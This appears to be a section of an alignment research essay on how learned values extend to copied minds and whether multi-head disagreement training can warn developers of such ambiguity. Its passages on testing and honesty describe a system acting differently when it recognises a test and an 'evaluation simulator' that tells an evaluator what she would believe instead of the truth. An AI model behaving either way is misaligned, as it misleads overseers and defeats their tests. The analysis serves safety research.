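Suppose a system learns to value people's welfare from judgements about a world in which each person has one body. Later, a technology makes it possible to copy a person's mind and run the copies separately. Let wᵢⱼ be the welfare of the j-th instance of person i, with j = 1 for the original. Here are three ways to extend the value:

- V₁ = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ counts every running mind.
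- V₂ = Σᵢ (average of wᵢⱼ over j) counts each person once, however many copies there are.
- V₃ = Σᵢ wᵢ₁ counts only the originals.

If everyone has one body, j is always 1 and all three extensions equal Σᵢ wᵢ. They then rank every pair of training outcomes identically, so no number of such judgements can distinguish them. Cases with identical twins don't help, because all three count twins as two people.

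There are two futures to compare for Ana and Ben. In one, nobody copies anyone, and both have a welfare of 8. In the other, Ana and Ben still have a welfare of 8 each, but there are also nine copies of Ana, each with a welfare of 3.

| Extension | No copies | Nine copies of Ana | Better future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V₁, every running mind | 8 + 8 = 16 | 8 + 27 + 8 = 43 | nine copies |
| V₂, each person once | 8 + 8 = 16 | 3.5 + 8 = 11.5 | no copies |
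| V₃, originals only | 8 + 8 = 16 | 8 + 8 = 16 | equally good |

A system that maximised V₁ would have a reason to make as many moderately happy copies as it could, while one that maximised V₃ would ignore the copies even if they suffered. If each copy's welfare fell to −5, V₁ would drop to −29 while V₃ stayed at 16.

De Blanc's method would choose among these extensions on the wrong grounds, because it picks the map that best preserves predictions. That map would probably treat each copy as a separate person, since copies move, speak and need resources separately. These facts are a good reason to model the copies separately, but they don't determine how much the copies should count.

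### Five premises for an early warning

The hope is that diverse-hypothesis training would show the developer V₁ and V₂ side by side before any copying machine exists. That requires five things to be true:

1. The model class contains the rival extensions.
2. The developer has inputs on which they disagree.
3. Training finds the rivals that matter.
4. The overseer can judge the disputed cases.
5. The deployed system follows the hypothesis she chose.

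The argument succeeds only if all five hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. The real probabilities depend heavily on the kind of change.

### Can the network express the rivals?

A predictor can use only what its input records. If the system receives a list of names and welfare scores with ten rows for Ana, it can add the rows (V₁) or average them (V₂), but it cannot compute V₃ unless the input marks the original. The same limit applies when a fixed set of features leaves out the relevant one.

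Language models largely avoid this problem for copied minds. They take free text as input, which can describe anything people can describe, and novelists and philosophers have written about copied minds for decades. Free text is much less likely to capture distinctions that no person has drawn. De Blanc points out that programmers can assign utilities by hand only if they understand the agent's ontology, and they may not understand one that the agent has learned from experience. A rival extension of the value might then depend on a quantity that the overseers have no word for and that the value model's input does not include.

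### Can invented scenarios stand in for unseen ones?

The methods need only unlabelled inputs that separate the hypotheses, and people or language models can write descriptions of situations that do not exist yet. They may not even have to foresee the technology involved. A doctor in 1850 could not have predicted heart transplants, but she could have listed the features that go with death and written cases in which one feature is present without another. One of those cases would have been "His heart stopped on Monday and he went home on Thursday". Twenty features form 190 pairs, and each pair can be separated in two ways, so 380 cases would cover them all. The same procedure, applied to the assumption that each person has one body, produces a case in which a person has two bodies.

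A theorem in *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) gives some support to checking a limited number of cases. The paper studies models in which a concept's log-probability is a sum of contributions from small groups of attributes. It proves that if two such models have equivalent features on a suitable limited family of attribute combinations, they have equivalent features on every combination. If only single attributes and pairs contribute, 20 yes-or-no attributes require 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 combinations, out of more than a million. But the theorem assumes this structure. If one value has an exception for a particular combination of three attributes, it could agree with another value on all 211 combinations and differ elsewhere.

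The procedure also works only for features already on the list. A list written before doctors could measure brain activity would have omitted it, so none of the 380 cases would have mentioned the sign that later replaced the heartbeat. A language model that writes the scenarios draws on the same human concepts and may share the value model's blind spots, particularly if both were pretrained the same way.

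Invented cases can also fail if they are easy to recognise as such, because the heads can then disagree by reversing their answers on anything that resembles fiction. D-BAT's models can do the same when the unlabelled images come from a different camera than the labelled ones. And a model's judgement about a story may not predict how it would act, just as conversation did not reveal how closely Baines and colleagues' models followed the charter. Scenarios should therefore require the model to make a decision that has consequences within the scenario, rather than give an opinion about it.

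Generated scenarios are a reasonable substitute for unforeseen situations that rearrange features people already recognise, as copied minds do. They offer little protection when a situation depends on a feature nobody has identified.

### Will training find the rivals that matter?

Any difference between the heads lowers the diversity penalty, so two heads might both count every running mind but differ over whether welfare includes being remembered after death. The 380 scenarios also allow far more possible sets of verdicts than a few heads can represent.

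However, a method could warn a developer without giving her the full list of values. Any two of V₁, V₂ and V₃ rank the futures in the table differently, so seeing two would show her that her data doesn't cover copies. She could then think of the third herself. Providing this warning is easier than DivDis's task on Waterbirds, where one of the heads needs to be correct.

She could also direct the search by training a pair of heads to disagree about one family of scenarios at a time. But if the penalty for agreement is strong enough, a flexible network will produce a conflict in every family, including conflicts between rules no person would consider, so a conflict under a strong penalty is uninformative. The weakest penalty that produces a conflict would be a better signal, since ordinary training might plausibly have produced a rival rule that appears under a weak one. This still relies on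 the rules that are simple for the network to learn being close to the rules that matter.

### Can the overseer judge the cases?

Few people have a settled view on whether ten copies of Ana count ten times. If an overseer answers anyway, the deployed system may depend on a guess. An early warning that models disagree is still useful, because it gives people time to work out an answer. Franklin and colleagues note that parliaments spend much of their effort clarifying concepts as new situations arise. A legislature that learned ten years in advance that its AI systems disagreed about copies could debate the question before anyone had made one.

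This reply assumes that the overseer understands the scenario. If a system describes two futures in terms of quantities that only it has discovered, she may not be able to tell that the case concerns anyone's welfare. A disagreement between heads would then look like noise to her.

### Will the deployed system keep to the chosen hypothesis?

Choosing V₂ before deployment may not be enough, because the system may keep learning. Franklin and colleagues consider continual learning essential, since concepts change as the world does and a fixed model degrades. But each update can also change the value, and in Baines and colleagues' models, a few contrary examples can be enough to change it. A policy can also differ from the reward model used to train it, much as the actor and critic in CoinRun learned different goals.

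A system might also distinguish tests from real use. The rule "Count each person once in a test and every mind otherwise" fits all the ordinary data and gives the approved answer to every test question. Tests that the system recognises cannot rule it out, and adding more such tests would only make the developer more confident in V₂. She could make tests harder to recognise, or check a sample of real decisions afterwards, but neither would guarantee that she found the rule.

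The best response to both problems may be to keep the rejected heads and run them alongside the system, retraining them after each update. If they disagree with the chosen head on a real input, the system can stop and ask, so nobody has to imagine the new situation in advance. However, the warning comes later, possibly after the first copies exist, and too late for decisions that must be made immediately or can't be reversed.

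### An impossibility theorem and its central assumption

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason for caution in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts its developers cannot observe.

Their central definition is goal-environment ambiguity. S is the set of conditions available for training, such as weather reports from certain countries. A training environment is ambiguous between the training objective U and another goal Ũ if the two goals have the same set of optimal policies under every condition in S. Ũ diverges substantially from U if, under some other condition, every policy that is best for Ũ is very bad for U. If U = V₂ and Ũ = V₁, a world with one body per person is ambiguous, and the goals could diverge in a world with copying machines.

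Lemma 1 concerns a training strategy that may output any agent that behaves optimally for a goal U throughout S. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent goal Ũ, the strategy may output an agent that pursues Ũ under new conditions. This is because an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere is also optimal for U within S, where the two goals have the same optimal policies. Training may therefore return this agent, which does very badly by U under the new conditions.

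Theorem 5.2 applies this to honesty. An evaluator rewards the answers she thinks are right. She might be a software engineer who judges whether the system has correctly identified faulty code. Suppose she is never wrong in training but would be wrong about some subtler faults outside it. If the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are optimal in training, it may return an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer the engineer would believe, instead of an honest agent.

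The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define in terms of the developers' knowledge. As far as the developers know, training might return either agent. Real training is much more likely to produce some of the functions that fit the data than others, so the theorem might not apply to a developer who understood these biases well enough. Knowing that training favors simpler functions is not enough, since the simpler function can be the wrong one. The theorem also shows only that training may go wrong, which is consistent with a strategy that produces an honest agent 99.9% of the time.

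Friedl and colleagues do not discuss methods that return several hypotheses and then ask a person to choose, but their definitions imply that each correctly answered question adds a new condition to S. If a correct answer about copied minds favours V₂ over V₁, the environment is no longer ambiguous between those two. Lemma 1 still applies to whatever ambiguity remains, so questions can keep removing rival hypotheses without ever providing a general guarantee.

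The honest agent and the evaluation simulator are harder to tell apart because they differ only where the evaluator is wrong. Her answer to any question that separates them will therefore favour the simulator, and adding that answer to the training data can make things worse. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in a broad class of simple question-answering environments, every agent that is optimal in training is dishonest if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict.

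A person can sometimes avoid this trap by choosing between the hypotheses instead of labelling cases. The engineer can say that she wants the system to track the code and not her opinion of it, even if she cannot tell whether a particular program works. She then needs to work out which head does that. In ACE's diamond-vault test, the developers could identify the right head because they knew which way it would disagree. Inspecting the heads' internal workings might also identify it, and the theorem does not cover that kind of feedback.

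The result does not cover ontological crises, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables. They ask what an honest answer would be about a variable that matches nothing in the agent's model. "How is Ana?" becomes such a question once there are ten of her. The theorem covers the easier case, in which the developers and the agent agree on what the question means.

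### What no amount of reward data can settle

Collecting more data of the same kind would not solve the problem either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain possible after infinitely many observations of various kinds. In the paper, a reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number to each transition from a state s to a state s′ through an action a.

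Suppose a person compares complete histories that could really occur, making random mistakes in a known pattern. Even infinitely many comparisons leave two kinds of change to R undetected. One is a form of potential shaping, which replaces R with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ (gamma) is the discount on future rewards and Φ (capital phi) is any function that has the same value in every starting state. The added terms cancel from one step to the next, so every complete history gains or loses the same amount. This ambiguity is harmless because it never changes which policy is best. The other undetected change is to the reward for any transition that cannot be reached from a starting state, which may take any value at all. In a world without copying machines, "Ana is copied" is an unreachable transition.

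Skalse and colleagues conclude that no guarantee is possible if the reachable states in deployment are very different from those in training. What the system learns about them will depend mostly on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm. They also prove that a smaller change can be enough. Suppose a treatment cures or harms a patient with equal probability, and the system learns only by watching an expert decide when to use it. Her decisions depend on the treatment's average reward, so they cannot separate these two accounts:

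| | Reward for a cure | Reward for harm | Average in training (50% cured) | Average after an improvement (90% cured) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended reward | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Rival reward | −10 | 20 | 5 | −7 |

The rival reward is absurd, but it fits the expert's behaviour perfectly, and it no longer favours the treatment when the treatment improves. Asking someone to compare a cure with a harm would rule it out immediately. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data whose ambiguities differ in this way always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. Within a single environment, however, most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities, so Skalse and colleagues suggest gathering data from several environments.

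Their analysis assumes a known relation between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where the planner p turns the reward R into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because a planner could produce that behaviour whatever the reward.

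Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not help identify what a person wants from how they behave. Let p(R) be the behavior that a planner p produces when the person wants R, and define the opposite planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so a person who wants the reverse of everything and is systematically bad at getting it behaves exactly like the original person. That explanation is about as simple as the true one, since it only adds two minus signs. Some useless explanations are even simpler, such as that the person wants nothing and merely follows habits. The argument depends on measuring simplicity by program length in a "reasonable" programming language, and "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

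To rule out such explanations, the developer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which cannot be derived from observation. Ordinary preference learning already makes one, that people usually choose what they prefer, and disambiguation relies on it too. When an overseer says that copies should count once, her answer is evidence about her values only if the developer assumes that she can recognise what she values in a case unlike any she has met. That assumption is reasonable for cows and coins but much less so for copied minds.

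### Is a partial warning better than none?

Supporters of these methods can accept all of this and still find the methods useful. If two heads disagree about copied minds, the developer has learned something true about her training data, and she can act on it even if the heads have missed a hundred other ambiguities. Friedl and colleagues' theorem and the limits on identifying rewards don't contradict this, because they concern guarantees.

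Agreement between the heads can also make a developer too confident. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that her system has a dangerous ambiguity, and that the method would reveal such an ambiguity 30% of the time. If the method finds nothing, her estimate should fall only to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.5) ≈ 41%. If she wrongly believes that the method finds 90% of dangerous ambiguities, her estimate will fall to 9%.

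That mistake can outweigh the method's benefit. Suppose her other safety reviews would catch 50% of dangerous ambiguities. If the method and the reviews catch problems independently, together they would catch 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. But if agreement between the heads reassured her so much that the later reviews caught only 20% of the rest, the total would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44%, less than the reviews would catch alone. The method helps overall only if the later reviews still catch more than about 29% of the ambiguities it misses.

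She can measure the detection rate for foreseen kinds of ambiguity by planting known examples in her data and counting how many the method finds. She can't do this for kinds nobody has thought of, and the detection rate for those could be far below 30%, so agreement between heads gives her little reason to review less.
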